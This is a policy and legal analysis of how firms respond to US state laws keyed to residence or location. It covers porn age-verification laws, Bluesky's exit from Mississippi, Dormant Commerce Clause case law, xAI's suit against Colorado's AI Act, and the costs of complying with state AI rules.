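Louisiana's age-check law took effect on January 1, 2023. It applies to websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic and requires them to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government identity document. Another 24 states have since adopted similar laws, according to Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*

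Pornhub, the largest of these sites, has blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all of the 25 states. It remains available in Louisiana, where visitors can prove their age without revealing their identity, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law does not cover it. Its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, stayed open in every state without checking ages. Neither response gave people in other states the protection the laws were meant to provide.

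Pornhub's competitors XVideos and XNXX both belong to a Czech company. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), a preprint by Lang, Listyg and colleagues, suggests that American states would have difficulty enforcing fines against that company. But Pornhub's owner is also foreign, based in Canada. Brown and colleagues think Pornhub complied because it was better known and had already faced a scandal over illegal videos. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, so their owner may have underestimated the risk.

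The published version of the study, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to examine how people reacted. The researchers estimated how searches would have changed in each state without an age-check law, based on states that had not adopted one. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance, although they had already looked at the results for Louisiana. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches changed as follows:

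| Search term | Change compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |

The preprint also reports a 4.3% rise in searches for "porn". In Texas, where a legal challenge delayed the law, searches for Pornhub fell only after the site blocked the state. This timing makes it more likely that the block caused the fall.

These percentages cannot show how many people switched from one site to the other, because each is relative to a different starting level. People who searched for "VPN" also may not have used one to get around a block. Google assigns searches to states by IP address, so when a Texan connects through a server in another state, her searches no longer count as Texan, which could exaggerate the fall in interest in Pornhub.

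Brown and colleagues avoided that problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 American devices between 2022 and 2024. The data company assigned each device to a location that did not change when its user connected to a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 pornography sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours were on sites that never restricted access;
- 30 hours continued on sites that did, mainly through VPNs;
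- 10 hours moved to sites without restrictions;
- 10 hours stopped.

The restrictions therefore cut the time people spent on the sites that imposed them by only about a fifth. The records did not show VPN use directly, so Brown and colleagues inferred it from the time people in restricted states continued to spend on those sites, which could include a few visits to a page announcing the block. The panel left out private browsing, and it contained only adults, so it cannot show how well the laws kept children away. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, but households with children reduced theirs more than households without.

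Pornhub can claim to have left a state even if many people there still use it. Utah tried to address this with a law on VPNs, but a court blocked the law in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Court Agrees with EFF* (2026).

### Bluesky in Mississippi

Some states also require age checks on general social networks. MediaPost's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Users* reports that Mississippi began to enforce its law in August 2025, after the Supreme Court refused an emergency request to stop it. On August 22, the social network Bluesky blocked every Mississippi IP address.

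Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) explained that the company would have had to check every user's age, obtain parental consent for minors and keep track of which users were children. Penalties could reach $10,000 per user. Bluesky said its small team could not spare the resources to build such a system. It had complied with Britain's online safety law, which required age checks only for certain content and features. Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi matches the prediction that a small firm will leave a small market to avoid a large fixed cost, although the company also objected to the law on privacy and free speech grounds.

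Bluesky was the first major social media platform to block an entire state, according to Techdirt's *Mississippi’s Broken Age Verification Law Forces Bluesky To Block All State Users*, whose author sits on Bluesky's board. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reports that the online journal service Dreamwidth planned a temporary block, while Nextdoor stopped only people under 18 in Mississippi from opening accounts. The law required parental consent for that age group.

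Bluesky said its block would last until the courts had resolved the challenges to the law. But it responded to later laws in South Dakota and Wyoming by introducing age checks in September 2025 instead of leaving, and by July 2026 its users in Texas faced them too (McGrady, 2026, *Bluesky Users in Texas Subject to Age Verification*). Once a company has built a system for one state, it can usually add another more cheaply. More platforms may soon have to choose between leaving a state and checking ages, because two federal appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia in October 2026 to enforce restrictions on young people's use of social media (Mullin, 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*).

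### Which of these rules depend on presence

None of the four main examples has a pure residence-based trigger like California's privacy law:

| Rule | What brings a firm under the duty | How firms decided whom to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado pay disclosure | It has a worker in Colorado and advertises a job that someone could do there | Where the applicant would work or live |
| Massachusetts vehicle data | It makes a car sold in the state | Where the owner lives |
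| Illinois biometric law | It collects the data mainly in Illinois | Where people buy or use the product |
| Age checks for pornography | People in the state can visit its site | IP address |

The age-check laws, at least as websites have applied them, depend on whether the user is in the state. The Illinois law works in nearly the same way, since it does not mention residence and courts ask whether the relevant events happened mainly in Illinois. Florida's social media law combines residence and presence by covering residents whom a platform has reason to believe are in Florida.

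Like any geofence, Bluesky's block would have missed a Mississippi resident visiting New Orleans. Under a residence-based law, that could have left Bluesky in breach even though it had tried to withdraw from the state. To exclude residents reliably, a firm would need to ask users for their addresses, which would cost more than the blocks Pornhub and Bluesky used.

### Why withdrawals are easier to find than compliance

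These cases probably exaggerate how often firms leave. A blocked website displays a message to everyone it turns away, and newspapers are more likely to report a job closed to Coloradans than an employer quietly adding a salary range. Batilo's website collected only exclusions, so it could not show how many employers had complied.

Employers probably ignored pay-disclosure rules much more often than they refused to hire the people the rules were meant to help, although exclusion received most of the press coverage. At the end of 2021, about 30% of Colorado's job advertisements still omitted pay, while the state had found that fewer than 1% of remote job advertisements excluded Coloradans. New York Fed researchers estimated that around 24% of the advertisements covered by the early pay laws still did not comply in January 2025.

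For cars and face recognition, there are only individual examples, and there is no count of companies that followed the law and kept their features available. Some exclusions may also go unrecorded. If a company decides not to launch a product in Illinois and never says so, people there may not know they were excluded.

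## What courts say about state rules for online services

A firm that wants neither to follow a state's rule nor to turn away the state's residents can ask a court to strike the rule down. Its chances depend partly on whether it has the tools to tell people in the state apart from everyone else. Court decisions in turn affect whether firms treat users differently by state.

Two legal questions arise when a state regulates a distant firm: whether the state's law may govern what the firm did, and whether the state's courts have the power to hear a case against it, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The answers can differ because a court in one state may apply another state's law. *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, by Goldsmith and Volokh, gives a hypothetical example in which Fox News, based in New York, repeats an accusation against a city councillor in Pennsylvania. If the councillor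 sues in New York, the court there will normally apply Pennsylvania's libel law, because most states decide libel cases under the law of the place where the plaintiff lives.

### The Dormant Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the Dormant Commerce Clause.

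Goldsmith and Volokh, law professors at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, describe two main tests for state rules. A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, and discrimination usually means favouring local firms over outside ones. A rule that treats both alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This second test is called *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 Supreme Court case.

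Firms that challenge internet rules have often also argued that a state may not control conduct outside its borders. The Supreme Court stated this principle broadly in 1989, when it struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighbouring states. Taken literally, the principle would invalidate many ordinary laws. For example, a franchise rule in one state affects the contracts that a company's lawyers write at its headquarters in another.

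### Two early views of the internet

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court in New York struck down a state law against using the internet for sexual communications "harmful to minors". The judge described the internet as "wholly insensitive to geographic distinctions" and concluded that no website could keep New Yorkers out. The judge therefore found that New York was regulating people in every other state and that the law's burden was extreme. The judge also found that sites could face contradictory rules from different states, and thought the internet needed uniform national treatment.

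On this view, a website could not differentiate between states at all, so any state's rule would become a national one. The court treated that as a reason to forbid state rules.

A court in Paris reached a different view of the technology three years later. Two French groups had sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo said it could not block French users alone. Three court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked users where they came from. The judge noted that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, and in November 2000 ordered it to block French users from the auctions of Nazi memorabilia.

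In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auction sites for all users, although the French court had relied on Yahoo's ability to treat French users separately. Yahoo said the French case was not the reason for the ban.

### How American appeals courts have ruled

Several of the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, followed *Pataki* in cases about sexual material and children. Challenges to other state rules for online business have had less success:

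| Year | Court | State rule | Commerce Clause challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Tenth Circuit | New Mexico, sexual material online | Succeeded |
| 2003 | Second Circuit | Vermont, sexual material online | Succeeded |
| 2004 | Fourth Circuit | Virginia, sexual material online | Succeeded |
| 2007 | Second Circuit | Connecticut, gift cards sold online | Failed |
| 2008 | Tenth Circuit | Kansas, online payday loans | Failed |
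| 2014 | Ninth Circuit | California, captions on CNN's online videos | Failed |
| 2021 | Sixth Circuit | Kentucky, price gouging on Amazon | Failed |
| 2022 | Eighth Circuit | Minnesota, dealers in precious metals | Succeeded |

The Second and Tenth Circuits have each ruled both for and against state rules for online services. The outcomes differ partly because the rules were of different kinds. A lender or a shop usually learns who its customers are, while anyone could open a page of text online in 1999. The technology had also changed by the time of the later cases.

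The CNN decision shows how much the newer reasoning depends on a service's ability to treat users differently by location. CNN argued that California was in effect regulating its whole website. The Ninth Circuit answered that CNN could offer captions to visitors in California and leave the site unchanged for everyone else. CNN already served different home pages by country and had not explained why it couldn't do the same for one state.

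### The argument from geolocation

Goldsmith and Volokh generalize this reasoning. They argue that whether a state's internet law is valid should usually depend on whether firms can cheaply and reliably find out which state a user is in. Firms already locate users to sell advertising, set prices, detect fraud and restrict films to the countries where they hold the rights. Goldsmith and Volokh therefore argue that courts should not assume differences between state laws are harder for a website to handle than for a chain of shops.

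Because geolocation is sometimes wrong, the two authors think a law is much safer if it excuses a firm that made a reasonable effort to locate its users. A state can also reduce the burden of complying. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court dropped its rule that a state could make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. The Court noted that South Dakota paid for tax software and protected sellers who used it from audit liability.

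In the Kentucky case, sellers complained that the state's price-gouging law affected the prices they charged elsewhere. The Sixth Circuit replied that this happened because Amazon had chosen to require a single national price. On this reasoning, if a firm applies a state's rule to all its customers because that suits its business, the cost of doing so is not a burden that justifies striking the rule down.

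### One law worked through

Goldsmith and Volokh test their argument on SafeBook, an imaginary social network based in Kansas. SafeBook bars people with criminal records from the parts of its site that children can visit. Wisconsin then forbids websites to discriminate against people with criminal records. A man in Madison with an old drug conviction wants to post on SafeBook.

If Wisconsin protects only a user's right to talk to other people in Wisconsin, SafeBook can record where he is when he posts, show the post to readers in Wisconsin and hide it from everyone else. A family in Iowa sees the same site as before. The cost is some software and storage, so the law should survive *Pike* balancing.

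The result depends on how Wisconsin treats mistakes. If the man's connection makes him appear to be in Iowa, SafeBook will block him by accident. A reasonable-effort standard would excuse the error. Under strict liability, SafeBook could avoid the error only by dropping its ban in other states too. The law would then burden people outside Wisconsin much more heavily.

If Wisconsin protects a Madison user's right to talk to anyone on the network, SafeBook must show his posts in Iowa, even if Iowans don't want to see them and SafeBook can accurately locate its users there. Goldsmith and Volokh call this version harder but think the argument for upholding it is powerful, because Wisconsin has an interest in how SafeBook treats him at home. The argument has to rest on that interest because geolocation can no longer confine the law's effects to Wisconsin.

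### Post's reply

Post, a retired law professor, objects in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that he knows of no public accommodation law written in the narrow form that makes the example easy. He also has four larger objections.

He begins with the work of finding out what the law is. Besides the states, the United States has 3,031 county, 19,495 municipal and 16,253 township governments. Suppose someone in Bethesda, Maryland, posts a job advertisement on SafeBook that asks for a photograph and says Scientologists need not apply, and a user in Petaluma, California, opens the page. SafeBook can use geolocation to identify which laws to look up, but it still has to find out what they require.

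Post argues that geolocation has increased the burden on websites. Under *Pataki*, a Kansas site could ignore New York's indecency law because it could not tell which visitors were New Yorkers. Once it can tell, it must either follow New York's law or block New Yorkers, and it faces the same choice for every other jurisdiction with its own rule.

Post also questions the assumption that SafeBook is doing business in Wisconsin whenever it exchanges information with someone there. Goldsmith and Volokh compare SafeBook to a theme park in the state. Post replies that one could just as well say the user has gone to Kansas, where SafeBook is headquartered. He calls their choice a legal fiction and says they don't defend it.

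Post's last objection is that an online business is exposed to other states' laws by default. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts sells only to people who walk up to it, and it becomes subject to other states' laws only if it expands. A lemonade website is open to the whole country from its first day, so its owner must pay for geolocation to stay out of other states, which Post calls "pay-not-to-play".

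Counting governments exaggerates the problem, since most townships probably have no rule that a website could break. A mail-order firm also has to look up the law of the places it ships to. The point about defaults is stronger, at least for small firms. Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi partly supports both sides. The company could block the state's IP addresses promptly, as Goldsmith and Volokh would expect, but it said its small team could not build the system the law required. Geolocation helps firms leave a state much more than it helps them comply with its law. Size thresholds like those in California's privacy law partly answer Post's objection by exempting many small firms.

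### What the pork case changed

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* reached the Supreme Court while the two sides were writing. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Producers argued that California was controlling farms in other states and that the cost outweighed any benefit to Californians. In May 2023 the Court ruled against them.

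All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects in other states. They read the 1989 beer case and its predecessors as cases about discrimination against outsiders. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) point out in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that this removed the main argument lower courts had used against state internet laws.

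On *Pike* balancing the justices divided in an unusual way:

- Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that judges cannot weigh a moral or health benefit against a business cost.
- Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought that the producers had not described a burden serious enough to weigh.
- Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson would have let the case continue.

Four justices thought that the alleged burden was substantial and that courts could weigh it against the law's benefits. Barrett agreed about the burden but didn't think courts could do the weighing. Two other justices thought courts could do it but didn't see a substantial burden. The producers lost because no majority held both views. Courts can still apply *Pike* balancing, and a challenger with better evidence could win.

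Goldsmith and Volokh think lower courts must follow the opinion about the missing burden because it is the narrowest. Under that opinion, a pork producer can give all its pigs more space (uniform adoption), separate the pork bound for California (differentiation), or leave the Californian market (exclusion). A law that leaves a firm those choices is not invalid just because the firm would prefer to carry on as before. They think the same is true of websites, provided the state accepts reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out.

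### Rules that follow a resident out of the state

Most of this debate concerns where a user is located. Goldsmith and Volokh say in a footnote to their first article that they leave residence aside because it would be impractical to determine. Their argument therefore supports a presence-based trigger more than a residence-based one. Even accurate geolocation misses a resident who is travelling, such as the Colorado loan applicant in Illinois.

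Post argues against them with an example about residence. A theme park in Texas does not have to follow Wisconsin's rules for visitors from Wisconsin, even if it can identify them by their driving licences. If knowing a customer's home state were enough to bring a business under that state's law, the park would have to comply.

The Eighth Circuit's 2022 decision in *Styczinski v. Arnold* is the closest ruling on residence-based triggers. Minnesota regulated dealers in gold and silver bullion, and its law covered any deal with a Minnesota resident, anywhere in the world. A dealer could break the law without making any sales in Minnesota. The court held that the law reached too far outside the state. Because the court objected to that reach, better technology for identifying Minnesota residents would not have saved the law.

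*Ross*, decided a year after *Styczinski*, weakened the legal basis for that decision but may not have eliminated it. In a footnote, the *Ross* majority distinguished the pork law from a law that directly regulates out-of-state deals by people with no connection to the regulating state. The Court did not say how much of a connection a firm needs.

By contrast, libel law generally depends on where the plaintiff lives, as the Fox News example shows, and publishers have long lived with that. A residence-based rule is therefore not automatically suspect. It is most open to challenge when it covers a resident who deals with an out-of-state firm while away from home. A court could refuse to apply the law in that case and leave it in force for residents who are in the state, who make up most of the people it protects.

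A legislature can avoid the problem by protecting residents only while they are in the state. Florida's social media law, which combines residence and presence, comes close. This wording also makes it cheaper for a firm to treat users differently by state, because the firm can then rely mainly on IP addresses.

### Where a distant firm can be sued

Personal jurisdiction rests on a different part of the Constitution, the guarantee of due process. A court may generally hear a case against an out-of-state firm only if the firm deliberately directed its conduct at the state and the claim arises from that conduct. For online services, the question is whether a firm that offers the same website to everybody has directed its conduct at any particular state.

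The Ninth Circuit considered this question in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin bought exercise clothes on his phone while in California, and Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment for the retailer. He alleged that Shopify also put tracking software on his phone and used his data to build a profile of him without his consent. A trial judge dismissed the case, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed, because Shopify served the whole country and had not singled out California.

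In April 2025 a larger panel of 11 judges reversed that decision by ten to one. It held that a firm can aim its conduct at California without treating the state differently from others. The court gave weight to Briskin's claim that Shopify knew from location data that his phone was in California when it installed the software, so its contact with the state was not an accident. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether Shopify had broken any law. The dissenting judge feared that firms would now face suits wherever a customer's phone happened to be.

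Other circuits have been less willing to hear such cases. In 2024 the First Circuit found too little evidence that Bloomingdale's had deliberately aimed its website tracking at users in Massachusetts. The Third Circuit reached a similar result in a Pennsylvania case about tracking on the Papa Johns website. A firm that tracks visitors the same way everywhere may therefore have to defend itself in California but not in Pennsylvania.

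### xAI's suit against Colorado

The first major test of a residence-based AI rule began on April 9, 2026, when xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to stop Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the state's 2024 AI Act. xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects that the Act protected any "Colorado resident" wherever that person was and wherever the decision took place. It gives the example of a healthcare company that has no premises in Colorado and buys Grok from xAI. A Coloradan visits one of the company's clinics in another state, and the clinic uses Grok in a decision about her treatment. xAI says that decision alone could make it liable under Colorado law, although the developer, the clinic and the patient were all outside Colorado. The complaint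 cites *Styczinski* and the footnote in *Ross*.

The complaint also makes a *Pike* claim. xAI says complying would require it to change its products nationwide and might require it to retrain Grok. It calls the benefit to Coloradans speculative because federal and state laws already forbid discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing. It also argues that AI systems, like the internet, railways and highways, need a single national set of rules.

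*Ross* confirmed that courts still protect the means of interstate transport from burdensome state rules. xAI makes that comparison because it wants similar treatment for AI. The complaint supports the comparison by citing the Tenth Circuit's 1999 decision, which followed *Pataki*. The Tenth Circuit's rulings bind the Colorado court, but it also upheld Kansas's rules for online lenders in 2008. Goldsmith and Volokh distinguish the internet's physical infrastructure from the content that passes over it. Under that distinction, a chatbot's answers look more like content.

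Colorado has not had to answer these arguments, because the court suspended the deadlines in the case less than three weeks after it began. Colorado could argue that the Act applied only to developers doing business in the state, and that xAI has ties there because, by its own account, Grok has many registered users in Colorado. It could add that xAI chose to offer a single national version of Grok. That reply would be weaker if xAI could prove that a separate version for decisions about Coloradans was technically impossible. In its complaint, xAI asserts that changes would be nationwide but gives little explanation of why it could not confine them. xAI has the better argument about the travelling patient, though winning on that example alone would leave most of the Act intact.

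### The Justice Department and the stay

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI.

The department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by government, and did not adopt xAI's argument about state borders. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises the department's two claims. The first is that Colorado would force developers to discriminate, because they could avoid liability for unequal results only by adjusting their systems according to race or sex. The second is that the Act permitted discrimination by exempting systems used to increase diversity or redress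 past discrimination. xAI makes its own equal protection claim and argues that the Act is too vague and violates the company's freedom of speech.

The Justice Department's complaint in xAI's lawsuit over the Colorado AI Act does not mention effects on other states, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). This is surprising because a December 2025 executive order had told the department to challenge state AI laws on Commerce Clause grounds, among others. If the department won on the grounds it raised, Colorado would lose its rules on discrimination by AI, but the court would have decided nothing about residence-based triggers.

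On the day the department stepped in, Weiser joined the other parties in asking for a pause. He had called the Act "really problematic" the year before, and legislators were expected to change it. According to the joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until he finished writing rules for it.

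A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. The terms appear in Chung's *Minute Order* (2026):

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.
- Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- Both terms also cover a law that replaces the 2024 Act, if the legislature passed it in the same session.

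The parties agreed to the pause, and the judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

### After the replacement

Colorado replaced the 2024 Act in May 2026, within the same session, so the order also covers the new law. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as narrower than the 2024 Act. The suit was still open in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

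The timetable now depends on Colorado's rules, which were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If Colorado adopted the final rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file its request. By then, the law would be in force, but the order would still bar Weiser from acting on violations.

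Crenshaw complains that businesses have little to base their plans on. Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but such a statement does not bind it. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect, or a formal grace period.

xAI will probably have to rewrite its Commerce Clause claim. Its complaint depends heavily on the 2024 Act's definition of a consumer as a Colorado resident, while Davis Wright Tremaine reads the new definition as also covering some outsiders who seek an opportunity in Colorado. A connection with an opportunity in the state is easier to defend than residence alone. The patient at an out-of-state clinic remains a problem if the new law protects her there as well.

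xAI's other suits have not settled the question. Cooper and colleagues report that a court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and that xAI appealed. In July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, but only on free speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed that decision too.

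### How these rulings affect what firms do

When courts uphold a state law because firms can geofence, they also make it easier for firms to confine the law to that state. A legislature that wants its law to survive in court has good reason to include a reasonable-effort defence, which makes differentiation cheaper. In the invented example used earlier to compare costs, uniform adoption was cheaper because firms faced penalties for overlooking residents. If the law excused those mistakes, differentiation would again be cheaper. The drafting that best protects a state's law in court can therefore reduce the law's benefit to people elsewhere.

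Firms in litigation also have a reason to say that they cannot separate their users by state. That argument won in *Pataki*, and xAI's claim that it would have to change Grok nationwide is a version of it. Such statements are poor evidence of what a firm would do if it lost. CNN, for example, resisted providing captions for California, but the court found that it could provide them only in California.

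Locating users can help a firm comply with state rules, but it can also expose the firm to suits. Goldsmith and Volokh observe that courts often treat steps to keep content out of a state as evidence that a firm was not seeking business there. A firm that uses location to block a state's users therefore gains some protection from that state's courts, but it may lose protection if it instead gives those users a special version, because doing so shows that it knew where they were and planned for them.

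This risk varies by region. Where circuits require proof that a firm targeted the state, a page built for Pennsylvanians could help a Pennsylvanian sue there, which is a small argument for treating all users alike. In the Ninth Circuit, *Briskin* largely removed the advantage of uniform treatment, since a uniform national service can be sued in California anyway. The difference matters little to a lender that has borrowers in every state and their home addresses, but more to a free service that has so far avoided learning where its users are, because it would have to start locating them to treat them differently by state.

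## Whom state and city AI rules cover, and which duties can be split by state

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the law xAI challenged, protected people because they lived in Colorado. Few other American AI rules rely on residence to the same extent. Some depend on where a job is or where an employer has staff, and others on how much computing a developer used to train a model. Both the trigger and the kind of duty affect how easily a firm can limit its compliance to one state. For example, a firm can offer human review only to Coloradans, but would struggle to limit a published safety plan to California.

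### What brings a firm under each rule

Many of these laws distinguish a *developer*, the firm that builds an AI system, from a *deployer*, the firm that uses it on or with people. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act | The affected person lives in Colorado | Notices, yearly impact assessments, reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Due June 30, 2026; replaced before it took effect |
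| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The person lives in Colorado or seeks an opportunity there | Notice, explanation of bad outcomes, human review, developer documents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Texas, HB 149 | The firm does business in Texas, makes a product that residents use, or develops or deploys AI there | Bans on certain harmful uses; state agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with AI | In force since January 1, 2026 |
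| California, AB 2013 | The developer offers a generative AI system to Californians | Public summary of the training data | In force since January 1, 2026; xAI is challenging it |
| California, SB 53 | The developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; some duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
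| California, automated-decision regulations | The person lives in California and the firm meets a CCPA threshold | Notice, opt-out, access to information, risk assessments | Automated-decision duties start January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A large developer builds, offers or runs a very large model at least partly in New York | Public safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
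| Illinois, employment law | The employer has staff in Illinois | Notice of AI use; no AI that has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois, therapy law | The firm offers therapy to the public in Illinois | Ban on therapy by AI without a licensed professional | In force since August 2025 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The job is in the city; the notice is for candidates who live there | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | City has enforced it since July 2023 |

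Only Colorado's 2024 Act and California's automated-decision regulations depend mainly on where the affected person lives. AB 2013 comes close, but it does not define "Californians", so a court would have to decide whether the word includes visitors. The answer would matter little, because almost any AI system that a developer offers to the American public is available to both residents and visitors.

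New York City's Local Law 144 has two triggers, the job's location and the candidate's residence. Suppose a bank uses software to rank applicants for a job in Manhattan, and one candidate lives in Brooklyn and another in Jersey City. The bank must have the software audited wherever the applicants live, but it only has to notify the Brooklyn candidate that it uses the software. The city lets employers post this notice on their careers page, where both candidates can read it.

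Texas uses residence as one of three alternative tests for which firms its AI law covers. Under *H.B. No. 149*, a firm with no office or sales staff in Texas is still covered if it "produces a product or service used by residents of this state". Most of the law's prohibitions do not mention residents, so they are not written to protect Texans alone. Some provisions refer to a "consumer", defined as a resident acting in an individual or household context, which excludes people at work.

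### Colorado's wider definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the 2024 Act, still covers residents and adds "any individual whose access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado is evaluated" in an important decision by a firm doing business there. A Texan who applies to rent a flat in Denver had no rights under the 2024 Act but will have them under the new one. The Colorado loan applicant who fills in the form while working in Illinois has rights under both.

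The wording does not settle whether a remote job counts as an opportunity "in Colorado", for example when a Denver company uses AI to reject a Georgian who would work from home in Atlanta. The definition also includes "an employee, a job applicant who is a Colorado resident". Read literally, this requires applicants to be Colorado residents but not employees. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as requiring residence for both. That is the more cautious reading, because the literal one could give a national employer duties to staff in every state.

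The law exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except in employment decisions. But a health-care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. A clinic in Denver has to give patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology, while a Utah clinic that does business in Colorado by treating residents there over video would apparently owe them the full set of notices and rights. Because the exemption favours local providers, the Utah clinic might have a better claim under the Dormant Commerce Clause than xAI had against the 2024 Act.

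### Notices and human review

Of the duties in the table, notices and human review are the easiest to divide by state. Their cost usually rises with the number of people who receive them, and a firm can provide them to one person without changing anything for others.

SB 26-189 contains three such duties, with very different costs. Before using AI in an important decision, a deployer must tell the person, though a prominent public notice near where the person deals with the deployer is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the AI's part in it. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider, which the deployer must allow "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision and access to the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the system's output.

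The public notice costs the same no matter how many people read it. A lender that puts a one-sentence notice beside its online application form would have to do extra work to hide the notice from Georgia residents, so the cost theory predicts that the lender will show it to everyone.

Providing the explanation costs a lender almost as little. Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit, and SB 26-189 accepts that notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The state law suggests adding a brief statement that AI influenced the decision and instructions for getting more information. The Ohio lender already sends a letter to every rejected applicant in the country, so it only needs to add a paragraph.

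The earlier cost model, applied here to invented numbers, shows which duties the lender would limit to Colorado applicants. Suppose the lender rejects 200,000 applicants a year, 4,000 of them in Colorado. Adding the extra paragraph costs $0.05 per letter, and maintaining a separate Colorado letter costs $15,000. If the lender offered human review, one in twenty rejected applicants would ask for it, and each review would cost $40. Checking the addresses of those who ask would cost $2,000 in total.

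| Duty | Everyone | Coloradans only | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph in the letter | $10,000 | $15,200 | Everyone |
| Human review | $400,000 | $10,000 | Coloradans only |

The lender would send everybody the paragraph but offer review only to Colorado residents. Its letter to a rejected applicant in Georgia might say that Colorado residents can ask for a person to reconsider, much as Walmart turned away visitors from Illinois on its privacy page. This result depends on the lender having to check the state of residence only of people who ask for review.

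Weak enforcement also gives firms less reason to extend human review to everyone as a precaution. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must generally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible and the firm did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature also gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would require the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. A firm that occasionally overlooks a Coloradan therefore has little to fear at first.

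### Assessments, audits and public documents

California's risk assessments, New York City's bias audits and the yearly impact assessment in Colorado's 2024 Act each cost a firm about the same no matter how many people its system affects.

The documents that SB 26-189 requires from developers also fit this description. A developer must give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limitations, along with instructions for using and monitoring it. It owes these documents only to deployers that do business in Colorado.

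Suppose the developer of the Ohio lender's model sells it to 300 lenders, 90 of which do business in Colorado. Writing the documents costs $60,000, extra copies cost nothing, and finding out which customers do business in Colorado costs $10,000. The developer should give the documents to all 300 lenders, which costs $60,000. Giving them only to the 90 would cost $70,000, and refusing to supply the 90 would cost $450,000 if each customer brings in $5,000 of profit.

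A developer with only eight such customers would do better to drop them. It would lose $40,000 in profit and spend $10,000 identifying them, a total still below the cost of writing the documents. The calculation also leaves out what a developer might pay to keep a frank list of its product's limitations from customers who have no right to see it, since the list may put off buyers or help someone who later sues.

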